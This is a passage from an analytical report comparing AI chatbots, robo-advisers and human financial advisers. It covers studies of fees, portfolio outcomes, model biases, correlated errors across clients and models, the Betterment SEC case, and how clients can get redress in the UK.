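A fair comparison would give AI and human advisers the same clients. Researchers could base these clients on real household records, as Ross and Lo recommend, and have trained actors play them, revealing each fact only when the adviser asks for it. The 60-year-old would mention her retirement date only if asked about her plans. Some clients would hold a false belief, such as that the ISA allowance is £25,000, and a few would need a solicitor or a debt charity more than an investment.

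Both sides would then work as they normally do. The human advisers would have their usual software, colleagues and a few days to reply, and the models would have web search and as many turns of conversation as the client would accept. Another group of advisers could use a model to prepare a draft, to test whether each can check the other. An editor would put all the final advice into one format so that the markers couldn't tell who had written it.

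The markers would need to give two scores. The first would record whether the advice contained an error serious enough to fail it outright. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations with investment advisers, has a similar pass-or-fail test for guaranteed returns, invented product facts and pressure to buy, separate from its marks for accuracy. The second score would be the cost of the errors in pounds, calculated from the tax and benefit rules wherever those settle the answer, as Yadav and colleagues did in rupees. A missing footnote would then add nothing to this score, and a £17,500 tax charge would count in full. At least two people should mark each case, because a difference between adviser and model means little if it is smaller than the difference between markers.

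Such a test would need about 700 cases on each side to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 10 and 15 per cent. Saturn hopes its software will bring the cost of a piece of regulated advice down to £800, and even at that price the human advice alone would cost £560,000. Developers would probably release new models before the markers had finished, so the researchers would have to keep the cases secret and test each new version on them.

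## Results for people who follow automated advice

Accurate, suitable advice can still leave a client no better off if the fee cancels out the benefit or the client never acts on it. Researchers have tracked the real accounts of people who used human advisers or robo-advisers, but most of the evidence on chatbots comes from simulations and experiments.

### What clients of human advisers keep

Canadians with advisers hold more in shares than those without, but they also have higher incomes and about twice the financial assets, so they might have held more shares anyway. Foerster and colleagues used a rule change to separate the adviser's influence from the client's. From February 2001, mutual fund dealers everywhere except Quebec had to register with a supervisory body and meet new standards for capital, reporting and training. Compared with households in Quebec, those in the other provinces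 became roughly 10 per cent less likely to use an adviser. From how their portfolios changed, Foerster and colleagues estimated that having an adviser raised the share of a household's portfolio held in risky assets by 30 percentage points.

If shares earn 6 per cent a year more than safe assets, those 30 points are worth 1.8 per cent a year. But the average client paid nearly 2.7 per cent a year in fees, about 1.7 points more than a life-cycle fund (another name for a target-date fund) charges. On C$100,000, the adviser's influence adds an expected C$1,800 a year, but the client pays C$1,700 more in fees than the fund would charge. That leaves the client an expected C$100 a year ahead, with another C$12,000 to lose if shares fall by 40 per cent. Feng and colleagues report slightly lower fees from the version published in 2017, about 2.5 per cent, or 1.5 points above a life-cycle fund.

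Even this calculation favours the adviser, because it assumes the client would otherwise have paid for a life-cycle fund. If the client would have left the money in a free savings account, the whole 2.7 per cent counts against the adviser, and the client ends up 0.9 percentage points a year worse off. Advisers did not make up the difference by choosing better funds or timing the market. They may have earned some of their fee in ways the records don't show, such as by saving clients tax or persuading them to save more. Still, fees erased much of the advantage, as King's College London reported for the private bankers.

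### A share-picking tool in India

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a free tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool handled only individual shares. It searched the client's existing holdings and up to 15 widely traded stocks for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio (the return above the safe rate, divided by volatility), and the client could make all the trades with one click. It used only three years of past prices, so it probably favoured stocks that had recently done well, as the Canadian advisers did.

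Clients who had owned only one or two stocks gained most. On average they roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who already owned more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer and earned no more than before. They also traded more, and because the brokerage charged for each trade, they paid more in fees. Across all users, monthly fees rose by about 15 per cent. Although the tool was free, it raised the firm's income, and the largest increase came from the clients with more than ten stocks, who benefited least. Nothing in the research suggests that the firm planned this.

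D’Acunto and colleagues also measured some well-known bad habits before and after clients first used the tool.

| Habit | Before | Change after using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Selling winners more readily than losers | Gap of about 2 percentage points | Down 0.6 points, or about 30% |
| Selling the best performers in the portfolio | 22% sold | Down 5.7 points, or about 26% |
| Buying after a run of price rises | Price up on 2.45 of the previous 5 days | Down 0.03 days, or about 1% |

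Clients barely showed the last habit to begin with. The other two improved partly because the tool's own trades are free of such habits. The data cover too short a period to show whether clients learned anything that would last if they stopped using the tool.

People who try a new tool may already be planning to change how they invest. To allow for this, the researchers used days on which the brokerage had its advisers phone clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up when advisers called that day. The habits faded in this comparison too, and poorly diversified clients again bought more stocks, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because the first group excludes people who answered and refused, while the second must include some who would have refused.

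### Vanguard's hybrid service

*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) is a larger study of a service closer to what most people mean by a robo-adviser. It followed 82,526 customers of the fund company Vanguard who had managed their own investments and signed up for its advice service between 2015 and 2017. They had a median age of 65 and a median portfolio of $282,000. Software proposed a plan, and a human adviser explained it and could adjust it within limits. Once the customer accepted, the service traded automatically. It checked each portfolio every quarter and rebalanced any that had moved too far from its target.

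| Average portfolio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In index funds | 47% | 83% |
| In international funds | 10% | 32% |
| In shares | 54% | 59% |
| In bonds | 24% | 40% |
| In cash | 22% | 1% |
| Annual fund charges | 0.19% | 0.09% |

The average allocation to shares rose only slightly, but individual allocations changed a lot in both directions. It rose by about 30 percentage points among customers who had held no shares and fell by about 30 among those who had held only shares. It rose by almost 15 points among customers under 40 and fell by about 12 among those over 60. Automated advice would therefore probably have reduced the risk taken by the 60-year-old who calls herself adventurous, whereas the Canadian advisers left clients near retirement with almost as much in shares as younger ones.

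Fund charges fell by half, but the service cost 0.30 per cent a year on portfolios of this size. A typical customer's total bill therefore rose from about $540 a year to about $1,100. That is still far below the $7,600 she would have paid at the Canadian rate.

Customers who started with no shares are closely comparable to the Canadian clients, because their holdings rose by the same 30 points. At the same 6 per cent premium, this is worth 1.8 per cent a year, or about 1.4 points after charges of 0.39 per cent. The Canadian client who would otherwise have used a savings account loses 0.9 points. For the average customer, the five extra points in shares are worth 0.3 per cent a year, which only just covers the advice fee. The average customer's main benefit was lower risk for a similar return. Customers' Sharpe ratios were on average 0.014 below that of the American stock market before they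 joined and 0.115 above it six months after. The published version, *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024), also reports higher Sharpe ratios and lower fund fees.

The service made the trades, so it clearly caused the changes in the portfolios. Performance is harder to judge because the results cover three years at most, and Utkus worked for Vanguard when the 2020 version came out. The customers had also chosen to join, and they were richer and paid lower fund charges than most savers.

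Customers with high costs, volatile portfolios and little invested abroad were the most likely to join and the least likely to leave. This is encouraging, because people who need advice often ignore it. Rossi and Utkus cite an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) in which researchers offered unbiased advice to German households and very few followed it. Vanguard's customers had to agree only once. The human advisers also made people much more likely to sign up and less likely to leave, so the results don't show how well the software would have worked alone.

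### Following a chatbot from age 22

Chatbot users have to make every trade themselves, year after year. Nobody has decades of records of people doing this, so Choukhmane and colleagues simulated them. They first asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI adviser in their own words and ask it how much to spend and how to invest. One participant asked only where to invest $50 to start with and $25 a month after that, according to Vereckey in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*.

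The researchers then created 1,000 virtual people who started work at 22 with no savings, retired at 65 and died by 90. Each simulated year had the same steps:

1. The researchers drew a real prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with the virtual person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replied in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.
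4. The virtual person did exactly that, and the simulation drew next year's pay, employment and market returns at random.

The advice would have moved most people towards what economic theory recommends. A third of the survey's respondents owned no shares, and the average respondent had about 30 per cent of their savings in them. Nearly all the virtual people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. They held about 65 per cent of their savings in shares on average, and this percentage fell after about age 45. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings, while almost every virtual person had more than that by age 30.

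Most of this improvement came from following the advice every year. When the researchers applied a single year's advice to respondents' actual finances, the average share in stocks rose by only about 5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

*AI managed household portfolios* is less favourable, concluding that language models recommend undiversified portfolios of large technology companies, influenced mainly by media attention. The conclusions may differ because Choukhmane and colleagues had people ask how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. Someone who asks which shares to buy will probably get a list of famous companies.

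The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing, so a chatbot would not have scored lower for telling a tenant to pay off a credit card before the rent, as some chatbots did in Saturn's test.

### Job loss, retirement and rebalancing

The advice was weakest when circumstances changed. Losing a job cut a virtual person's income by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 advised cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. Suppose a worker takes home $5,000 a month, spends $4,000 and has $30,000 in the bank. If she lost her job, received $2,500 a month in benefits and followed this advice, she would spend about $2,000 a month. In the researchers' economic model, she would keep spending nearly $4,000 and take about $1,500 a month from her savings, which would last about twenty months.

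Real households also cut back sharply after losing a job, so the advice is no worse than common behaviour. But 84 per cent of the model's answers mentioned keeping money easy to access, and a worker who builds an emergency fund on this advice should be able to spend it in an emergency.

Retired people got similarly cautious advice. More than 98 per cent of the recommended withdrawals were 4 per cent of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. For the 60-year-old with £60,000, 4 per cent is £2,400 a year, less than half of the £5,000 she needs on top of her pensions. Some caution is reasonable, because at £5,000 a year her savings would run out when she was about 75. But a fixed percentage ignores how well her pensions would support her after that. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume that people value spending next year about 3 per cent more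 than spending now, whereas economists usually assume that people value it slightly less. In defence of the advice, they suggest that a high savings target may suit people who tend to miss their targets.

GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance. It usually advised them on where to put new savings and left the existing mix alone. If a saver has £36,000 in shares and £24,000 in bonds, and shares rise by half while bonds stay flat, the portion in shares goes from 60 to 69 per cent. GPT-5.2's portfolios drifted with the market about twice as much as those of real households in an earlier study. Vanguard's much simpler software, which checks portfolios quarterly, would have corrected the drift.

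A more careful prompt solved some of these problems. The researchers wrote one that listed the person's circumstances, set out assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The advice then relied less on round numbers, and spending fell less after a job loss, though the model still seldom rebalanced. Adding only the person's full financial details to an ordinary prompt had changed little, so the improvement must have come mainly from the assumptions and instructions. A chatbot's maker could build those into the product so that users would not have to write them.

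### Who wrote the prompt

The wording of the prompts also affected the virtual people's wealth. Average wealth at 60 was about $60,000, or 4.1 per cent, lower when the simulation used only prompts written by women than when it used only prompts written by men. Savings were almost the same, but the model recommended about 3 percentage points less in shares when women wrote the prompts. Prompts from people who got at least one question wrong on a financial literacy test led to $46,000 less wealth than prompts from people who got every question right. The largest gap, about $100,000, was between prompts from people who had used AI for financial advice before and prompts from people who had not, mainly because the model told the newcomers to save less.

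Women might get different advice because they ask different questions, or because the model treats women differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83 per cent of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Whichever label was added, the recommended share in diversified stock funds that year was 0.96 percentage points lower for prompts written by women than for those written by men. Labelling the writer as a woman rather than a man lowered the share by 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the prompt. About two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point gap therefore comes from differences in what women and men write, and one-third from the label.

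Vereckey's summary applies the same split to the gap in wealth at 60, but the experiment measured only one year's advice, and the researchers say the two are not directly comparable. The label is also a stronger signal of gender than most users give, because few prompts state the writer's gender so bluntly.

The two parts of the difference need different remedies. The women's prompts more often mentioned debt and safe accounts, and the men's more often mentioned stocks and strategy, so some of the difference may reflect what each person wanted. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend, because the label gives the model only an average for women or a stereotype, not a particular woman's income or attitude to risk. Race labels had almost no effect, perhaps because developers train models to ignore them. The researchers didn't test subtler clues, such as names or dialect.

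### How far people follow a chatbot

Real people don't follow AI advice as exactly as the virtual people followed GPT-5.2's. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 South Korean employees who choose their own workplace pension investments. Each divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw an AI system's recommended portfolio, and could then revise their own. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulated market.

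Half of them, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the others saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models were current when the experiment took place in spring 2024. To measure how much of the difference between the two portfolios reached people's final choices, the researchers gave every portfolio $p$ a position between the cautious advice $C$ and the aggressive advice $A$:

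$$\text{position} = \frac{(A-C)\cdot(p-C)}{\lVert A-C\rVert^2}.$$

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages. The cautious portfolio is at position 0 and the aggressive one is at position 1. If they differed only in that the cautious one had 30 per cent in shares and the aggressive one 70, a person with 50 per cent in shares would be at 0.5.

People who saw the aggressive advice finished 0.37 further along this scale than people who saw the cautious advice. Individual behaviour roughly accounts for this figure, since 81 per cent of participants changed their portfolios, 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice, and they went about half the way, which together give 0.38. At this rate, two chatbots whose recommended share allocations differed by 40 percentage points would leave their users about 15 points apart. The figure was 0.41 with a short explanation of the reasoning and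 0.32 without one, but the difference could be due to chance.

Following advice partway reduces the harm from bad advice more than it reduces the benefit from good advice. In the textbook model used earlier, the loss from holding the wrong proportion of equities grows with the square of the error. Suppose one client holds only cash and gets correct advice, while another already has the right portfolio and gets bad advice. If each moves a fraction $m = 0.37$ of the way, the first gains 60 per cent of the possible benefit ($1-(1-m)^2$), and the second suffers 14 per cent of the possible harm ($m^2$). A client who already holds too much in shares and is advised to buy more is less protected, because each further increase does her more harm than the last. The protection also shrinks when advice is repeated. Someone who gets the same advice every year and moves 37 per cent of the remaining distance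 each time is three-quarters of the way there after three years.

The advice changed how much risk the Korean participants took, but Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in Sharpe ratios between the two groups. Many participants also misjudged when to ignore the advice. After the task, 27 per cent said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but the researchers calculated that this was true for only 3 to 6 per cent.

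There is much less evidence about people who have acted on a chatbot's advice with their own money. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 per cent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The figure is hard to believe because only 25 per cent of Americans in Verasight's survey had used AI for their finances. If both surveys were right, about three-quarters of users would have lost more than $100. The 19 per cent figure comes from Pearl.com, which sells access to professionals. Some respondents may also have counted an ordinary fall in the market as a loss from bad advice.

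The closest evidence on real results comes from a dedicated AI investment service, not a general chatbot. Choukhmane and colleagues describe *AI meets DIY* (2026), a study by Austin Moss, Jackie Wegner and Sarah Zechman of data from an AI-powered investment adviser. Investors acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse risk-adjusted returns. Like the overconfident Koreans, they may have replaced good recommendations with worse ideas of their own. They may also be people who take poorly rewarded risks anyway, or they may have intervened because their investments were already doing badly.

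## Errors that reach many clients at once

Most of the results so far are averages across clients, so they don't show whether clients get bad advice at different times and for different reasons, or many get it at once for the same reason.

Suppose an adviser, human or software, has $n$ clients and gives each of them bad advice with probability $p$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two clients. It is 0 if a mistake with one client makes a mistake with another no more likely, and 1 if the adviser always gets both right or both wrong. The variance of the number of clients harmed is

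$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The part before the bracket is the variance for unrelated clients. Inside the bracket, $\rho$ is multiplied by $n-1$ because each client is paired with every other client, so a small correlation can add a lot to the variance when there are many clients. With 10,000 clients and $p$ at 5 per cent, the expected number harmed is 500 for any $\rho$, but the spread around 500 increases greatly as $\rho$ rises.

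| Correlation between clients | Standard deviation of number harmed | Equivalent number of unrelated clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 219 | 99 |
| 1 | 2,179 | 1 |

An adviser whose error rate is 2.8 per cent in half of all years and 7.2 per cent in the other half has a correlation of only 0.01. At a correlation of 1, all 10,000 clients get bad advice in one year out of twenty, and none do in the other years. The last column divides $n$ by the bracket, which gives the number of clients with unrelated errors whose overall error rate would be equally unpredictable.

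The correlation matters to a firm that has to compensate everyone in the same year, to a couple who use the same adviser, and to anyone who holds the same investments as the clients if the clients all sell at once. It does not change an individual client's chance of bad advice, which is 5 per cent in every row.

### Betterment's tax software

The robo-adviser Betterment offers tax-loss harvesting, which means selling a fund that has fallen in value and buying a very similar one. The client stays invested and can set the loss against taxable gains. At a tax rate of 15 per cent, a $1,000 loss saves $150. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), faults in this service between 2016 and 2019 cost more than 25,000 client accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

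| Fault | Accounts that lost out | Total lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accounts every other day while advertising daily checks | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Did not disclose limits for clients who combined two portfolio strategies | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors switched the service off | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

Each fault affected every account with a particular feature and no others. One of the coding errors, for example, disabled the service for more than 600 joint trust accounts. The correlation was therefore close to 1 inside each group and close to 0 outside it. The smallest group lost the most per account.

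The coding errors were accidents, but Betterment chose to check accounts less often because of limits on its trading volume. It did not analyse the effect on clients, and it kept promising daily checks in some of its marketing for more than three years. The SEC found that the firm lacked reliable procedures for the engineers who changed the software to communicate with the compliance staff who reviewed what clients were told. Betterment settled for $9 million, to be distributed to affected clients, without admitting or denying the findings. The case supports the view that failures depend on the firm, although a human adviser who overlooked one client's tax losses would not have overlooked those of 600 others at the same time.

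An error in shared software may harm only some of the clients who use it. Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting service was supposed to avoid wash sales, in which an investor sells at a loss, buys back much the same investment within thirty days and loses the tax benefit. The SEC found that wash sales occurred in at least 31 per cent of enrolled accounts over more than three years.

### Chatbots that lean the same way

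A coding error affects only one firm, but chatbots from rival companies can have similar biases without sharing any code. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. They sent 270 prompts, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk, and compared the portfolios with a cheap global stock fund.

| Investment risk | Chatbots' portfolios | World share fund |
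|---|---|---|
| Too much in one country | Over 93% in US shares | 59% in US shares |
| Too much in a few industries | More in technology and in non-essential consumer goods | Market weights |
| Chasing trends | Up to 28% in the three most heavily traded shares | 9% |
| Active investing | Over 51% in active funds or individual shares | None |
| Cost | Significantly higher | 0.07% a year |

If American shares fell by 30 per cent and other shares held steady, someone with $10,000 in shares would lose about $2,800 if the money were divided between countries as in the chatbots' portfolios, and $1,800 if it were in the world fund. Users of all three chatbots would take the larger loss at the same time.

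Some of the American tilt may be reasonable. The prompts were in English and in dollars, so the models may have assumed an American investor, and a world fund is only one possible benchmark. The models are also old, but when Winder and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the portfolios again carried more of these risks than the benchmark, with an even heavier concentration in a few industries.

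Newer models share a different bias, toward artificial intelligence. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five recommendations on investing, study, careers and start-ups. Artificial intelligence appeared in 41 per cent of the investment lists, although the prompts did not mention it. Because there is no known correct rate to compare this with, the researchers also asked for salary estimates, which they could check against official records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11 per cent and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5 per cent, and all 11 leaned the same way. A saver who switched between these chatbots would therefore probably not escape the bias. Differences between clients might not help either, since Ross and Lo found that models in the GPT-5.4 family gave different clients fairly similar portfolios.

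### Whether a second chatbot is a second opinion

A client who checks one chatbot's advice with another may get the same mistake twice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

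Suppose two chatbots each get 20 per cent of such questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Agreement still cuts the risk of error from 20 per cent to 8, but 8 per cent is about four times the risk if their errors were unrelated.

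Consulting more chatbots may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, though some outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

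Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement is peculiar to AI. Even models with nothing in common will fail together on hard questions. When the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will hide the blind spot. The researchers could not tell whether the models shared blind spots or the questions were just hard.

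Why models fail together matters little to the client, because a second chatbot that fails on the same question is no use to her either way. It matters more for the comparison with human advisers. If models fail together because the questions are hard, human advisers may well fail on them too, and a human reviewer would catch fewer errors than supporters of mixed advice hope. People and models also share some sources. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' investment ratings closely followed those of human analysts, and more so when the analyst's rating was in the text.

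### Whether similar advice could move markets

Central bankers share Gensler's worry that investors who rely on the same models will sell together and deepen a fall in prices. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is simulating such herding. The American central banker Michael Barr raises a similar concern in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*.

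Regulators have little data on whether AI is making firms' trades more alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions, and few of them collected any such data.

The evidence comes mostly from simulations. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) built a market in a single share and gradually replaced random traders with language models. When the models had a sound estimate of the share's true value, the price followed that value more closely as more of them traded. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Agreement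 between advisers therefore helps when their information is good.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that advise clients and also trade for them. One company's chatbot accounted for 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculates that, at that level of concentration, the views of any number of clients vary like those of about two independent investors. As in the last column of the earlier table, the equivalent number of unrelated clients approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows, and here the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.49. Spreading clients evenly over many providers would raise the number only to 3.5, because the models agree with one another.

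But these shared opinions did not cause market-wide selling in the simulation. They mostly moved money from some shares to others, which crowded clients into the same companies. The heavy selling came from automatic rules that cut a client's holdings, all on the same day, when prices swung sharply or losses passed a limit. Agents with these rules produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as a robo-adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client every 21 trading days. Together, varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over several days and capping the agents' share of trading cut extreme selling by 63 per cent, while using more providers had no effect.

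These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how agents trade, but the same mechanism has operated without chatbots. Kohli notes that in October 1987, formulas for selling shares as prices fell governed $60 billion to $90 billion of investments, and in August 2007, funds with similar computer-selected holdings sold together.

Most chatbots don't yet trade for their users, and the South Korean employees described earlier moved only about 37 per cent of the way towards an AI system's advice. For now, chatbots seem more likely to lead many savers to buy the same shares than to set off a crash, but that could change if savers let them trade. The Bank of England acknowledges in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* that more personal advice might also reduce herding.

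### Thousands of advisers with one employer

A human adviser's errors are also correlated across clients. In the Canadian records, the adviser's identity alone accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in how much clients held in shares, so the amounts held by two clients of the same adviser had a correlation of roughly 0.22. If bad advice clusters just as strongly, and 100 independent advisers have 100 clients each, the standard deviation of the number of clients harmed is 104, nearly five times the figure for clients whose outcomes are independent.

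If all 100 advisers work for one firm, and its training, sales targets and product list create a correlation of just 0.01 between clients of different advisers, the standard deviation rises to 240, slightly more than in the second row of the earlier table. A weak influence on all clients can add more variation to the total than a strong influence on small groups. Sales staff who mostly never met one another sold payment protection insurance to millions of people in this way. The Canadian advisers made the same mistake across different firms, since hardly any of them recommended index funds.

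The difference between people and software is one of degree. A bank's staff vary in how they apply its sales targets, and some ignore them, while a program applies its rule to every client it covers. The nearest direct comparison comes from hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research in which American employers' bias against black applicants varied widely between employers, whereas language models' biases are correlated. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can try a fairer one, but that does not help if every employer uses similar models.

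### One repair for everybody

Betterment ended its reduced checks for every client at once on 24 April 2019, when it resumed checking all enrolled accounts daily. The more clients a fault affects, the sooner it must be repaired to limit the harm. Suppose a bad habit among human advisers costs 500 clients £1 a day each for five years, a total of £912,500. A software fault that costs all 10,000 of a firm's clients £1 a day each reaches that total in 91 days, so it does less harm only if the firm repairs it before then. Betterment's reduced checks lasted more than three years, and each of its coding errors lasted more than two and a half.

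Fixing the program also doesn't compensate clients for what they have already lost. After fixing one of the coding errors, which dated from April 2016, Betterment told affected clients that they might have missed some opportunities in 2018. It gave some of them credits totalling about $28,600 for that year and nothing for earlier years. It wrongly concluded that the error in the trust accounts had cost clients nothing.

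Chatbots are harder to fix because no single line of code causes the tilt. Winder and colleagues added an instruction to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management. Trend chasing fell to about the world fund's level and the share of active investments fell by about a third, but roughly 80 per cent of the money in shares still went to American companies. A developer could build such an instruction into a chatbot for all its users.

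A correction that reaches every client can introduce a new error that they share. If a developer had built the warning about unreliable risk answers, described earlier, into a popular chatbot, clients who had refused all risk would have started getting riskier advice on the same day.

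## Who finds the errors and who pays for them

The SEC could make Betterment compensate its clients because it had authority over the firm. What a client can recover for bad advice depends largely on who gave it. If an adviser puts 90 per cent of the 60-year-old's savings into shares, which then fall by 40 per cent, she loses £14,400 more than she would have with 30 per cent in shares.

### A complaint about a licensed adviser

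If a British firm authorised by the FCA gave the advice, the client must complain to the firm first. The firm has eight weeks to give a final response, according to the consumer website MoneySavingExpert. The client can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free. She generally has six years from the date of the advice, or three years from when she should have realised something was wrong, if that is later. The second limit matters because bad advice can go unnoticed for many years, as it did with payment protection insurance (PPI).

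The ombudsman decides whether the advice was suitable, and usually tries to put the client in the financial position suitable advice would have left her in, which here means paying her about £14,400. Her case is strong, because the firm had to ask about her plans and her file should show a retirement date three years away. Advice firms must have insurance or similar cover for such claims. If the firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. A levy on other financial firms funds the scheme, so their clients probably bear some of the cost.

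An American client would usually take a broker to arbitration run by FINRA. No national fund covers bad advice if the broker can't pay.

These protections are worth little to the average client, though they are worth a great deal to a few. The FCA's review of ordinary British advice found about 4 per cent of it unsuitable. If each unsuitable recommendation cost £14,400 and every victim recovered the full amount, redress would be worth £576 per client, less than one year's fee of 1 per cent on £60,000. If only one victim in five recovered the money, it would be worth £115. The larger benefit may be that firms give bad advice less often when they expect to pay for it, but that is harder to measure.

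### The same advice from a general-purpose chatbot

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) said in its response to the Mills Review that "advice" from unregulated AI platforms falls outside its remit. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* says that a client who gets bad advice from an AI model is left with only the advice.

She could sue the chatbot's maker, but the terms of use weaken her case. In its 2025 American terms, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous year's payments, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. British consumers have different terms, and British law does not enforce unfair ones. Mills notes that consumer protection law may sometimes provide redress, but cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that the law's effectiveness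 can depend on the context. She would probably have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and that the chatbot's answer caused a loss on shares she chose to buy herself. Her claim would also be too large for the small claims procedure in England and Wales, which is generally limited to claims of up to £10,000.

Some lawyers doubt that general-purpose chatbots are unregulated. The FCA's published position is that chatbot users are not receiving regulated financial advice, but Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. The dispute is about what counts as advice. In Britain a business needs authorisation to carry on a specified activity, such as making personal recommendations about investments, whatever technology it uses. A chatbot that tells the 60-year-old which fund to buy seems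 to do that, even if its maker never intended to offer financial advice.

Even if Fatchett is right, she would not automatically gain access to the ombudsman. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2025) described the steps for extending the ombudsman's remit in a ruling on a request about a different activity. The FCA must first assess whether the activity could be a regulated one and whether the extension would serve its objectives, such as consumer protection. It must then add the activity to its rulebook.

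Many users don't know how little protection they have. In the survey for the Mills Review, only about two in five people correctly identified the protection available to someone using tools like ChatGPT for financial advice. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. The FCA has asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers, which might persuade some people to check an answer before acting on it. But in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, telling investors about a bank's interest did not make its chatbot any less persuasive. Disclaimers also would not compensate people who lose money anyway.

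Sometimes a human adviser discovers a chatbot's error. Debt charities and other support groups told Mills about clients who had first asked a general-purpose chatbot and got wrong information. Advisers then had to guide them back to safer options, which is difficult because people often keep relying on misinformation after someone has corrected it.

### When a regulated firm runs the chatbot

A client who gets bad advice from her bank's chatbot can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman. The ombudsman said in February 2026 that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of British financial firms were using it. This may be because firms use AI mostly for tasks that clients never see, or because clients don't know that AI played a part in the decisions they complain about.

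The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot comes from outside finance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages to an Air Canada customer whose grandmother had died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly said that the customer could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The customer had kept a screenshot of the answer, so there was little dispute about its wording.

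Responsibility becomes less clear when several companies take part. For example, some financial firms already offer apps inside ChatGPT. Mills outlines who might be liable under five arrangements.

| What the client uses | Who may be liable |
|---|---|
| Her bank's own app | The bank |
| An AI company's app linked to financial firms | The financial firm, and the AI company for its own part as intermediary |
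| Her phone's built-in assistant | Mainly the financial firm, though the phone platform may share liability |
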